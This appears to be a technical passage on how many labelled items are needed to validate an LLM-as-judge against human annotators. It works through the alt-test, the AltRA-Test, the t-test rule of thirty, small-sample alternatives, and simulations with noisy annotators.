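Of the company's answers, 23% were untied. At the 0.018 threshold, the formula requires about 88 answers for a margin of ε = 0.15 and about 198 for ε = 0.1, if the judge performs as well as the annotators. The company had 100 answers, enough for ε = 0.15 but only about half the number needed for ε = 0.1.

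Adding annotators makes the threshold stricter, but only slowly. With five annotators, the judge needs three wins, and the third-smallest p-value must be at most 0.013. With ten, it needs five wins, and the fifth-smallest must be at most 0.0085. For the judge in the table, using ten annotators raises the number of items needed at ε = 0.2 from 78 to about 94.

Testing several domains at once can require more items per domain. In the earlier case of five domains with three annotators each, a judge that is good everywhere needs p-values of at most 0.015, which takes about 82 items per domain at ε = 0.2. If it is good enough in only one domain and wins two comparisons there, both p-values must be at most 0.002, which takes about 125 items. The number of items needed in one domain therefore depends partly on how the judge does in the others.

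KiloGram, the collection of tangram descriptions, gives a rough check of this arithmetic. It has 50 annotators, so a judge needs 25 wins, and the 25th-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0056. Calderon and colleagues report a ρ of 0.61 for Gemini-1.5-Flash and 0.53 for GPT-4o. If there are no ties, those figures mean advantages of 0.22 and 0.06. By the formula, at ε = 0.1, Gemini-1.5-Flash would need about 106 items per annotator and GPT-4o about 445. The annotators labelled 144 on average. Gemini-1.5-Flash won against 66% of them and passed, while GPT-4o won against 20% and failed. GPT-4o may have been as good as the typical annotator but been tested on too few items to show it.

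### Power against one annotator and power for the whole test

All these figures give the judge an 80% chance of winning against one annotator. Its chance of passing the alt-test can be higher or lower, depending on how it compares with each annotator and how strongly the results of those comparisons are correlated.

Suppose the judge is as good as each of the three annotators and is tested on 78 items at ε = 0.2, enough for 80% power in each comparison at the 0.018 threshold. The three results are correlated because when the judge contradicts a unanimous verdict, it loses to all three annotators at once. In the company's data, the correlation between any two of the comparisons is about 0.5, which gives the judge about an 84% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance would be about 90%.

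The chance of passing can also be much lower. For example, in a task with more than two labels, the judge might be level with A but 10 points behind both B and C. All three differences are within the margin of 0.2. With 78 items, the judge has an 80% chance of winning against A but only a 27% chance against each of the others. If the three results were independent, it would pass about 40% of the time. The second-easiest annotator to beat matters most for planning, since two wins are enough to pass.

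### The same arithmetic for the AltRA-Test

The AltRA-Test pools the annotators into one statistic, so it runs only one test and needs no correction for multiple testing. Omar and colleagues suggest that this makes better use of the labels, and in their simulations the gain over the alt-test was largest with few items. But the number of items needed also depends on the margin, and the AltRA-Test's default margin can be much narrower than any value recommended for the alt-test.

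For the company's data, the two margins can be put on the same scale. With three annotators and two labels used equally often, alpha drops by 0.064 when the items on which the judge does worse than a person outnumber those on which it does better by 4.8 per 100. The default AltRA margin is therefore equivalent to an ε of about 0.048. At that margin, a single test needs about 620 answers for 80% power if the judge is level with the annotators. The alt-test would need about 860 because of its correction, which supports the idea that pooling saves labels.

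Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items often suffice, but their simulations measured how often the test passes judges that are more accurate than the annotators. A judge 10 points ahead of the company's annotators would need only about 62 answers. The pattern is similar on real data, where 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with the standard prompt, and in 59 of those 71 the panel's alpha was at least as high with the judge as without it. A hundred items may therefore well be enough to pass a judge that improves on the annotators, but are unlikely to be enough for a judge that only equals them.

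### Planning with uncertain inputs

The formula requires values for *a* and the share of untied items, which nobody knows before labelling. A pilot sample can give a usable estimate of the ties, but not of *a*. From the company's 100 answers, the 95% interval for the judge's advantage over A runs from about −0.10 to 0.08. At ε = 0.1, about 40 items would be enough if the true advantage were at the upper end, but no number would be enough if it were at the lower end. Assuming *a* = 0 is safer than using the advantage observed in the pilot. Kotawala similarly distinguishes planning with a difference chosen in advance from plugging in the observed one, and uses the latter only to describe how much a benchmark of a given size can resolve.

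The formula also assumes that items are independent. SummEval contains summaries of 100 articles by 16 different systems, and a judge that misreads one article may misjudge all 16 summaries of it. Kotawala's adjustment for such groups multiplies *n* by

1 + (items per group − 1) × ICC

where the ICC, or intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the results are within a group. If the company took ten answers from each conversation and the ICC was 0.1, the multiplier would be 1.9, and 56 items would become about 106. Real groups can matter more than that. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. Making up for that would take about nine times as many questions. In Kotawala's data, the sample needed to separate two models rose from 432 questions to 13,621 once the calculation allowed for subject areas. Those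 groups averaged 859 questions each, so even an ICC of 0.036 was enough to have that effect. Taking one answer from each of 100 conversations is therefore much better than taking ten answers from each of ten.

A further assumption is that the company chooses *n* in advance. If it tests the judge after every batch of labels and stops at the first pass, a bad judge gets several chances to pass by luck. Some tests account for repeated testing by using a stricter threshold each time. On the leaderboard that Kotawala studied, such a test needed about 2.15 times as many items.

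### What more items do to ω and ρ

ω, the share of annotators the judge beats, depends on the test's power, so its average value over many samples rises with the number of items for any judge within the margin. ρ, the average share of items on which the judge does at least as well as a person, involves no test. Calderon and colleagues note that more items leave its expected value unchanged and only reduce its variance.

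A judge that does better than each annotator on 25% of items, worse on 25%, and ties on the rest has a ρ of 0.75. The table leaves out the correction for multiple testing.

| Items | Average ω at ε = 0.1 | Average ω at ε = 0.2 | Average ρ | Standard error of ρ against one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.043 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.031 |
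| 400 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.022 |

The judge is the same in every row, so a study that reports an ω of 0.3 and another that reports 0.9 may have tested equally good judges on different numbers of items. Their values of ρ would be similar, though an estimate from 50 items could easily be off by 0.12 in either direction.

The last column is the ordinary standard error of a proportion, √(0.75 × 0.25/*n*). Averaging over three annotators reduces it by less than tripling the number of items would, because the three comparisons share the same items and the same judge's labels, so an unusually hard sample affects all of them. For 100 items, the standard error would fall from 0.043 to 0.025 if the comparisons were independent, but only to about 0.035 if the correlation between them were 0.5.

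In the company's case, averaging over the three annotators doesn't make the estimate more precise. The judge loses only on the unanimous verdicts it contradicts, so its share is always the same against each annotator (0.88 here). The standard error of the company's ρ is 0.032, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 0.94.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, found a related limit in ratings of machine translations. They split the variation in people's scores into real differences between translations and noise from the raters. A hypothetical perfect rater would remove the noise, but the average score would still depend on which translations were sampled. One automatic metric was as reliable as 600 ordinary ratings per system, or 300 from the perfect rater, so removing all the noise reduced the number of ratings needed by only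 about half.

Averaging helps much more when many people each label a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* has only ten items per annotator. With 36% of them untied, a judge would need to be about 23 points ahead of a given annotator for the test to have 80% power at ε = 0.2, even without a correction. ρ, however, uses all 2,880 ratings in that study. Because different people rated some of the same pairs, ρ is less precise than it would be with 2,880 independent observations, but it is far more precise than a test on one person's ten ratings.

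### Deciding on one judge or choosing between several

To decide on replacement, the company needs the test behind ω, because ρ doesn't account for sampling error. An average alone can mislead. In four of Omar and colleagues' 201 combinations, the panel's average alpha was at least as high with the judge as without it, but the judge failed because the result was too uncertain. In 12 others, the average was lower with the judge, but the test showed that the loss was within the margin.

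ρ is more suitable for choosing between judges, since two judges of different quality can both have an ω of 1. Both judges should be compared on the same items, because the same items tend to be hard for both, so much of the random variation from item selection cancels out. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, this pairing adds statistical power without requiring more items.

Ranking judges can take more items than approving one. Suppose two judges have ρ values of 0.80 and 0.75 against the same annotator, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting the difference with 80% power in a two-sided test takes about 550 shared items, or about 1,090 for each judge if they label separate samples. If the better judge's ρ is 0.85, about 126 shared items are enough. So 100 items can be enough to approve both judges at ε = 0.2 but too few to tell which is better.

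## The thirty-item rule for the t-test

The t-test and the sample-size formula both assume that the average difference between judge and person follows a bell curve across samples. By a popular rule of thumb, about 30 observations are enough to make this approximately true, however the individual values are distributed. This is why Calderon and colleagues set 30 items as the minimum for a valid t-test, though a test with so few items often has too little power.

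### Where the number comes from

The rule comes partly from printed tables. In *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), Student complained that nobody had said clearly where "small" samples end and "large" ones begin. Student was the pen name of William Gosset, who worked at the Guinness brewery and often had only a few measurements. He worked out a distribution that is exact for samples of any size if the individual values follow a bell curve, and tabulated it for 4 to 10 observations. Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) included a table whose last row, for an infinite sample, gives the bell curve's cut-offs. In many later textbooks, the row just above it is for 30. The one-sided 5% cut-off there is 1.70, close to the bell curve's 1.645, so researchers with larger samples could ignore the t-distribution.

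Lewis and Sauro argue in *Do Statistics Really Require 30 Participants?* that this convenience became a general rule about sample size. They point out that the rule is an odd reason to avoid the t-test below 30, because Gosset designed the test for small samples.

The rule is easier to justify for data that do not follow a bell curve. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the distribution of the average of independent values approaches a bell curve as the sample grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how quickly. Brewer (1988), in *Statistical Rules-of-Thumb*, reviewed six best-selling textbooks and found cut-offs for a "large" sample that ranged from 10 to 120.

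Smith and Wells (2006), in *Central Limit Theorem and Sample Size*, found little or no documented evidence for the rule of 30 and ran simulations to test it. When they drew whole numbers from 10 to 30 with equal probability, averages of 30 values departed from a bell curve in 19 of 20 runs. Scores from a personality questionnaire needed samples of about 175 before their averages fit the curve. These results probably make the rule look worse than it is. Each run compared 10,000 averages with the curve, enough to detect departures that would barely affect a t-test, and Smith and Wells did not measure the effect on the test's error rates.

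### Thirty values of −1, 0 and 1

The alt-test's differences can only be +1 (person better), −1 (judge better) or 0 (tie), so they are far from normally distributed. Whether 30 of them are enough for the t-test depends on how many are ties and how evenly the rest are split.

Suppose only 5% of items are untied, as might happen on an easy task or when one label dominates. The chance that 30 random items are all ties is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If they are, the standard deviation is zero, and the *t* statistic is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Some software stops with an error, and some returns minus infinity, which looks like an overwhelming win for the judge. With 100 items, the chance of all ties drops to 0.6%.

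Student had the same problem when he tested his theory on the heights of 3,000 criminals, recorded to the inch and drawn in groups of four. In three groups all four men had the same height, which gave infinite results, and he replaced these with the largest finite ones.

Lopsided data cause a different problem. Skewness measures how far a distribution leans to one side, and is 0 for a symmetric one. For the alt-test's differences it is

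skewness = *d*(1 − 3*u* + 2*d*²) / σ³

where *d* is the person's average lead over the judge, *u* is the share of untied items, and σ² = *u* − *d*² as before.

The statistician William Cochran proposed a crude rule based on skewness. As Kott and Levine (2024) state it in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, an ordinary 95% interval is reasonable when *n* is more than 25 times the squared skewness. Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, extended the rule to cases where the standard deviation also comes from the sample, as in a t-test. Their version requires *n* to be more than 28 + 25 × squared skewness. Qing and Valliant, in *Extending Cochran's Sample Size Rule to Stratified Simple Random Sampling*, say this keeps the coverage of a 95% interval at 94% or more and justifies the textbook figure of 30 when there is little skew.

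| Judge better | Person better | Squared skewness | Cochran's rule | Extended rule | Chance that 30 items all tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 12% | 0.0 | 0 | 28 | 0.04% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.0 | 0 | 28 | 21% |
| 0% | 10% | 7.1 | 178 | 206 | 4% |
| 0% | 5% | 17.1 | 426 | 454 | 21% |

The first row compares the company's judge with annotator A. Its wins and losses nearly balance, and 30 items are enough for a valid test. The second row is just as balanced, so neither rule flags a problem, but *t* could not be computed for a fifth of samples. A skewness rule therefore needs a separate check on the number of untied items.

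The last two rows describe experts who never disagree with each other, so the judge can only tie or lose on each item. At ε = 0.1, a judge that errs on 10% of items is at the margin and should win the t-test no more than 5% of the time. But with one error in 30 items, *t* is −2.0 and the judge wins, and it makes one error or none in 18% of samples. Even with 100 items, it wins 12% of the time. Samples with few errors also have a small standard deviation, which pushes *t* further below zero when the sample underestimates the judge's error rate.

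At 30 items, the alt-test's correction for multiple comparisons happens to fix the problem in this case. All three comparisons give a p-value of 0.0275, just above the threshold of 0.0273, so only a sample with no errors can pass, which happens 4% of the time.

Cochran's multiplier of 25 is also too low for the alt-test, whose t-tests are one-sided. By Qing and Valliant's formula, the number of items must be about 121 times the squared skewness to keep the actual error rate of a one-sided 5% test to 6%. For the third row, that is about 860 items.

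Even that figure ignores the gaps between possible averages. Draper and Guo (2021), in *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem*, show that data that can take only a few fixed values need a further correction, which shrinks no faster than the one for skewness as the sample grows. For example, the chance of getting 45 to 55 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 0.729. The uncorrected normal approximation gives 0.683, and widening the range by 0.5 at each end removes almost all of the error.

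### Evidence from language-model evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova tested intervals on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each value, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no scores), 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times.

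With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals had the 92.5% coverage mentioned earlier. An exact calculation for the same setup gives coverage of about 87% with 30 items, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. Much of the shortfall comes from models that happen to get every item right or every item wrong, because their intervals have zero width. For a model with an accuracy near 50%, coverage at 30 items would be much higher than the 87% average.

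Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions. This setup is closer to the alt-test because the difference on each question is again −1, 0 or 1. All the non-Bayesian methods they tried fell well short of their stated coverage in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons and also offer one as an alternative to the Wilson interval for a single model.

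They expect critics to reply that the CLT works well when its assumptions hold. They agree, but answer that the alternatives are as easy to use and do no worse in large samples. They also reject any fixed number above which the CLT becomes safe, so the "few hundred" in their title is a warning about small evaluations, not a universal minimum to replace 30.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) later reported a similar result for AI agents that operate computers. Its simulations used success rates from real evaluations, many of them close to 0 or 1. With three runs per task, the usual interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

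### The Wilcoxon test below 30 items

With fewer than 30 items, Calderon and colleagues advise a test that does not assume the differences follow a bell curve, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. Brewer found textbook advice to switch to this test below 6, 8, 10, 15, 25 or 35 observations, and also advice not to use it below about 8.

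The test does assume that the differences are symmetric around the value being tested. Differences of −1, 0 and 1 cannot be symmetric around a margin such as 0.2. To include the margin, a researcher would subtract it from every difference, which leaves 0.8, −0.2 and −1.2. Ranked by absolute value, ties come lowest, then items on which the person did better, then items on which the judge did better. This order is the same for every margin between 0 and 0.5, so the p-value is too.

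Suppose a company labels 25 items. The human annotator does better on four, the judge does better on none, and the rest are ties. The Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.02, so the judge wins at ε = 0.2. It would also win at ε = 0.01, even though it lost on 16% of the items. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.30 at ε = 0.2, which is much more sensible. If the judge's true error rate were 20%, exactly at the margin, it would make four errors or fewer in 42% of samples, so the Wilcoxon fallback would pass it in this comparison about eight times as often as it should.

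Leaving out the margin doesn't help. The usual version of the test drops ties, and since all the other differences have the same size, it only counts whether the judge or the annotator won more often. Fisher did this kind of count for ten patients who had tried two sleeping drugs. One showed no difference and the other nine all slept longer on the same drug, which would happen by chance only twice in 512 trials. Ignoring the tied patient is reasonable when the question is which drug works better. But ties are much of the evidence that a judge is good enough, and without a margin the judge would have to beat the annotator to pass.

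### Alternatives for small samples

An exact binomial test is a safer fallback. The researcher counts the items on which the judge did worse and tests whether their true share of all items is below ε. If it is, the average difference must be below ε too, because the judge's wins can only reduce it. With 30 items and ε = 0.2, the judge can lose on up to two items and still win the comparison (p = 0.044, before any correction). The test works at any sample size, but it ignores the judge's wins. For the company's judge against A, the p-value at ε = 0.15 would rise from 0.002 to about 0.25. Exact tests that use all three outcomes have more power but are harder to calculate.

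Because the differences always lie between −1 and 1, researchers can also use Hoeffding intervals, which rely only on such limits. According to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025), these intervals have at least the stated coverage but are much wider than ordinary ones. For the alt-test they are too wide to be practical. At ε = 0.2, a judge would need 150 items to win a comparison even if every item were a tie.

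A Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about the three shares (judge better, person better, tie) and updates it with the data. If every split is equally likely at the start, this amounts to adding one imaginary item of each kind. After 30 ties, where the t-test gives no result, there is then a 98% probability that the judge's loss is below 0.1. With so few items, the starting assumption affects the result. This probability is not a p-value, so it can't be used directly in the alt-test's correction for several annotators.

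The bootstrap interval described earlier, called the percentile bootstrap, assumes no particular curve, but it can be unreliable with 30 items. If all 30 are ties, so is every resample, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes this failure for any sample made up entirely of zeros. More resampling cannot fix the bootstrap's unreliability. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples per dataset and still got intervals that contained the true value too rarely. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals from 30 yes-or-no scores contained the true value only 80% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

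Adding one success and one failure to the data before resampling can help. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and accuracy tested. Adding two of each was worse, and coverage sometimes fell to 25% with fewer than 50 items and an accuracy of 90% or 95%. Those results are for yes-or-no scores, and the alt-test's three-valued differences may behave differently. The AltRA-Test's verdict also depends on a bootstrap percentile, so it needs similar caution when a sample contains very few disagreements.

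## Simulations in which the correct labels are known

When a judge fails a test on a real dataset, researchers can rarely tell from the human labels whether the judge was worse than the annotators or the sample was too small. A pass is just as hard to check. To measure how often a test reaches the right verdict, researchers need to know in advance which judges should pass.

One real dataset, CIFAR-10H, allows a check of the AltRA-Test. Thirty people sorted each of its photographs into one of ten classes, and the photographs also have original labels, which Omar and colleagues treated as correct. On 300 of these photographs, people matched the original labels 94% of the time. Nine of the 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. The test therefore agreed with the accuracy comparison for 44 of the 45 combinations,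 but only on one easy task at one sample size. In a simulation, researchers set the accuracy of both the people and the model, and can repeat the test thousands of times with any number of items.

### How the simulated annotators make mistakes

The simulations of the alt-test and the AltRA-Test share a basic design. Each simulation first draws at random how common each label is, then gives every item a true label at those rates. Each annotator has a noise level. An annotator with a noise level of 0.2 reports the true label 80% of the time and otherwise picks a label at random, with common labels more likely. The judge works the same way but has its own noise level.

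A random pick is sometimes correct, so the error rate is lower than the noise level. In Omar and colleagues' basic setup, which has four labels, the error rate averages 60% of the noise level. A noise level of 0.1 means about 6% errors, and 0.5 means about 30%.

This design also ties noise to Krippendorff's alpha. Two annotators agree beyond chance only when both report the true label, so with many items

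human alpha = (1 − human noise)²

Alpha is 0.81 at a noise of 0.1 and 0.25 at a noise of 0.5. The company's three annotators have an alpha of 0.36, which would correspond to a noise of 0.4.

### The alt-test with three simulated annotators

Calderon and colleagues generated 50 datasets of 500 items with six annotators each. They resampled each dataset 50 times, taking three of the annotators and between 30 and 200 items, and ran the alt-test on the resamples.

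A judge with less noise than the annotators passed with fewer items. One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but noise there is an error rate, so the less noisy judge must have the advantage. More accurate annotators made the test harder to pass because the judge could outperform them by less. When the judge and the annotators were equally noisy, the judge passed at ε = 0.2 with fewer than 50 items. Raising everyone's noise together increased the number of items needed, since more disagreement produces fewer ties.

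The sample-size formula for one comparison helps to interpret "fewer than 50". With four equally common labels and a noise of 0.2 for both the people and the judge, the judge needs about 50 items for an 80% chance of reaching a p-value of 0.018. If the noise is 0.4 for both, it needs about 79 items, and with 40 it would have about an even chance. So 50 items give good power when the people and the judge are fairly accurate, but a chance closer to even when they are not.

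Adding categories increased the number of items needed when annotators were reliable and reduced it when they were unreliable. The same formula shows why. The table gives the number of items needed for 80% power in one comparison at ε = 0.1, again with a p-value of 0.018. It assumes that the labels are equally common and that the judge has a noise of 0.2, the value used in the paper's simulation.

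| Human noise | Human alpha | 2 labels | 4 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 355 | 1,910 | over 12,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 127 | 201 | 241 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 58 | 58 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 51 | 45 | 31 |

With two labels, half of all random picks are correct. In the first row, the judge errs on 10% of items and each person on 5%, so the 5-point gap is well within the margin of 10 points. With ten labels, random picks are rarely correct, so the judge errs on 18% of items and each person on 9%. The gap is now 9 points, just inside the margin, and the number of items needed becomes very large. In the last row, the judge is more accurate than each person, so a wider gap works in its favour.

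Lucky picks are only part of the explanation. Suppose the judge errs on exactly 20% of items whatever the number of labels. If people err on 10% of items, going from two labels to ten raises the number of items required at ε = 0.2 from 124 to 197. If people err on 40%, the number falls from 34 to 25. With two labels, everyone who errs on an item picks the same wrong label, so a panel that errs often will often agree on the wrong answer, and an accurate judge gets no credit for the right one. With ten labels, people's mistakes are spread across different wrong labels, so this happens less often.

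The number of items a company needs for a validation depends on the annotators and the judge as well as the number of labels. Fine-grained categories take many items to validate when the annotators are careful and the judge is slightly worse than they are. When the annotators are careless, fine-grained categories can make it easier for a good judge to pass.

### Pass rates for the AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues assigned one of five noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.5, to the annotators and one to the judge, which makes 25 pairs. The judge is less noisy than the annotators in ten pairs ("better"), noisier in ten ("worse"), and equally noisy in five. For each pair, they generated ten datasets of 600 items with six annotators per item, and drew ten samples from each dataset. Each sample size therefore has 100 verdicts per pair and 2,500 in all.

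| Items | Better judges that pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 98% |

Worse judges passed less than 5% of the time at every sample size.

These rates are averages over judges whose advantages over the annotators vary widely. The ten better judges have, on average, 0.2 less noise than the annotators, which makes their error rate about 12 percentage points lower. The smallest advantage is about 6 points. The company's own judge has no such advantage, so the 88% rate at 100 items does not apply to it.

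The alpha formula extends to panels that include the judge, so the expected effect of each replacement can be calculated exactly. With a panel of three,

change in alpha = ⅔ × (1 − human noise) × (human noise − judge noise)

For annotators with a noise of 0.3, human alpha is 0.49 and the default margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.49), or 0.051. The judge is within the margin if the value in the last column is above zero.

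| Judge's noise | Change in alpha | Change plus margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.047 | 0.098 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | −0.093 | −0.042 |

The number of items needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the value in the last column. Validating an equally noisy judge therefore takes nearly four times as many items as validating the slightly better judge in the first row. Validating the judge with a noise of 0.4 would take more than a hundred times as many as validating the equally noisy one.

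That third judge is worse than the people but within the margin, so the test should pass it given enough items. The same is true of a judge with a noise of 0.5 among annotators with a noise of 0.4. The latter was the only worse judge whose pass rate exceeded 5% at 200 items, and it passed 8% of the time. (If the true rate were 5%, eight or more passes in 100 would still occur about 13% of the time, so the excess may be luck.) With enough items, both judges would almost always pass, and the average pass rate for the ten worse judges would rise to about 20%. The rate of under 5% therefore applies only to samples of a few hundred items at most.

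The default margin comes from the same simulations. As Omar and colleagues raised the constant *c*, which sets the width of the margin, the pass rate for better judges rose steeply until *c* reached 0.1 and then levelled off. The pass rate for worse judges stayed at about 1% until then and reached 5% near 0.135. They chose 0.1, which also gave acceptable results when they changed how labels and errors were distributed. This value is conservative for small samples, where worse judges passed only about 1% of the time. They suggest that researchers with few items calibrate a larger *c* for their own sample size. A different mix of better and worse judges could have led to a different default.

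### Why two labels need more items

When Omar and colleagues varied the number of possible labels, results were worst on binary tasks. Better judges passed 82% of the time with two labels and 200 items, compared with at least 98% with four or more labels. With 100 items, the pass rate on binary tasks was even lower.

The paper attributes this to chance agreement, which is high when there are only two labels. In this generator, however, the number of labels affects the sampling error of alpha but not the expected change in alpha. Alpha divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, which averages 0.33 with two labels and 0.60 with four. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies the random variation, so the number of items needed rises roughly in proportion.

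Uneven label frequencies probably also explain much of the drop. The generator draws these frequencies at random, and one label covers more than 90% of the items in a fifth of its two-label datasets, but in only 0.4% of its four-label datasets. When one label is that common, a sample of 200 items may contain few examples of the rarer label, which makes alpha very unstable. The company's answers are split evenly between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so its judge's odds should be better than 82%. They could be worse than 82% for a company looking for a rare fault in its chatbot's answers.

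The earlier table shows the opposite for the alt-test, where an equally noisy judge needs 127 items with two labels and 201 with four. The results differ because the tests' margins use different units. Two labels produce many ties, which helps in the alt-test. In the AltRA-Test, the margin is a proportion of chance-corrected disagreement, so the margin corresponds to very few items when chance agreement is high.

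### Judges that only match the annotators

The main pass rates exclude the five pairs in which the judge and annotators are equally noisy, but the paper's simulations of the two-sided equivalence version give some idea of how such judges perform.

Omar and colleagues first ran the equivalence test with *c* at 0.1 and 200 items, and the pass rate for better judges fell from 98% to 3%, as it should. They then widened *c* to 0.125. The pass rate stayed below 5% for judges whose noise differed from the annotators' by at least 0.2. Equal judges passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

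Showing that a judge behaves just like a person therefore requires well over 300 items, even in these idealized conditions.

The figures also limit how often an equal judge can pass the ordinary AltRA-Test, which is the lower half of the equivalence test. An equal judge is about as likely to raise alpha as to lower it, so it should pass the two halves equally often. If it passes both halves 7% of the time, it can pass the lower half at most (100% + 7%)/2, or about 54%, of the time. The same calculation gives limits of 68% at 200 items and 76% at 300. These limits apply to the wider margin of 0.125, and the default of 0.1 makes passing harder.

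With 100 items, a judge that is exactly as good as the annotators has at best about an even chance of passing. The earlier calculation for the company's data also gave a requirement well above 100, at about 620 answers for 80% power.

### The three tests on the same data

Omar and colleagues also ran their simulated datasets through the alt-test and the one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test, which only checks for a loss of agreement.

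A test with a wider margin passes more good judges, but also more bad ones. To compare the tests fairly, the simulations varied the margin of each and recorded both pass rates at every setting. Each test was then scored by how many good judges it passed while passing no more than a given share of bad ones.

The AltRA-Test did best at 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300 items. Its lead was largest in the smallest samples and shrank for better judges, as all three tests approached a perfect pass rate.

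The AltRA-Test's lead also depends on the kind of task. In the basic setup, some labels are much more common than others. When all labels were equally common, or when the labels formed a scale and mistakes fell on neighbouring values, both the AltRA-Test and the alt-test could pass every better judge while passing fewer than 5% of the worse ones. The one-sided Statistical Turing Test did worse than both. A company with balanced labels, 200 items and the same annotators throughout would gain little accuracy by switching from the alt-test to the AltRA-Test.

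In tests of equivalence, the two-sided AltRA-Test passed more equal judges than the original Statistical Turing Test when both passed fewer than 5% of unequal judges. At looser settings, they performed almost the same. He and colleagues give several values for the fraction that scales their margin but don't recommend one, so it is difficult to say how their test would perform in ordinary use.

The team that designed the AltRA-Test ran this comparison. The team includes the alt-test's creators and used their original code, so it probably implemented the alt-test well. But it also chose the error model, the noise levels and the definition of a better judge. A comparison by an independent group would be stronger evidence, particularly for the Statistical Turing Test, which the team had to implement from its description.

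### Mistakes that people share

In the basic setup, annotators make mistakes independently of one another, but real annotators often make the same mistakes. For example, all three of the company's annotators might accept a chatbot's answer that is confident but false.

To imitate this, Omar and colleagues chose one tempting wrong label for each item. An annotator who would otherwise have picked at random chose the tempting label half the time. Both the annotators and the judge had this bias in one version, and only the annotators had it in the other. Each test used 200 items and one fixed setting: *c* = 0.1 for the AltRA-Test, ε = 0.1 for the alt-test, and a fraction of 0.5 for the one-sided Statistical Turing Test.

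| Test | Worse judges that pass, shared bias | Better judges that pass, shared bias | Worse judges that pass, only people biased | Better judges that pass, only people biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test | 2% | 100% | 2% | 91% |
| Alt-test | 1% | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| Statistical Turing Test (one-sided) | 7% | 97% | 9% | 91% |

When only the people are biased, the alt-test appears to pass far too many bad judges, partly because the simulation still defines "worse" by noise level. The tempting label is always wrong, while a random pick is sometimes right, so the bias raises the people's error rate from about 60% of their noise level to about 80%. Annotators with a noise level of 0.4 then err on about 32% of items, and a judge with a noise level of 0.5 errs on about 30%. The simulation counts that judge as worse although it is slightly more accurate. With noise levels of 0.3 for the people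 and 0.4 for the judge, the two error rates are equal.

Some of the 18% are thus reasonable passes, and others involve judges whose real disadvantage is smaller than the noise levels suggest. The AltRA-Test is stricter here, at 2%, partly because it penalizes a judge for avoiding mistakes that the annotators share. Shared mistakes make the annotators agree more with each other, so a judge that avoids them lowers the panel's alpha.

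Annotating more items cannot fix a bias that the judge shares with the human annotators, because every replacement test uses the human labels as its reference, a limit that Omar and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulation with a shared bias, worse judges still failed because they also made mistakes of their own.

### Less orderly annotators

Other changes to the basic setup made less difference. When each annotator leaned towards particular labels, the AltRA-Test still passed 99% of better judges and 1% of worse ones with 200 items. Better judges passed at least 98% of the time and worse judges at most 2%, whether each annotator labelled all 200 items or only one. This supports using the test on crowdsourced data in which few items share an annotator.

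The choice of agreement measure mattered more. Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected coefficient, gave almost the same results as alpha. Mean squared error lowered the pass rate for better judges to 88%, and its square root, RMSE, raised the pass rate for worse judges to 9%. The default margin is meant for chance-corrected measures, so researchers who use another kind need to recalibrate the margin.

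Omar and colleagues also split ten annotators into two groups with different ideas of the correct label, with splits ranging from 9/1 to 5/5. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it was a little noisier than the annotators. When one group was much larger, a judge that followed the smaller one rarely passed, however accurately it reproduced that group's view. Labelling more items only makes the test a more precise measure of agreement with the majority.

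The most worrying case, a judge that picks labels at random, never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. A judge that always gave the most common label passed at most 32% of the time, and only when human alpha was close to zero. The recommended minimum alpha of 0.2 therefore leaves some room for error, which a small validation needs because it estimates alpha imprecisely.

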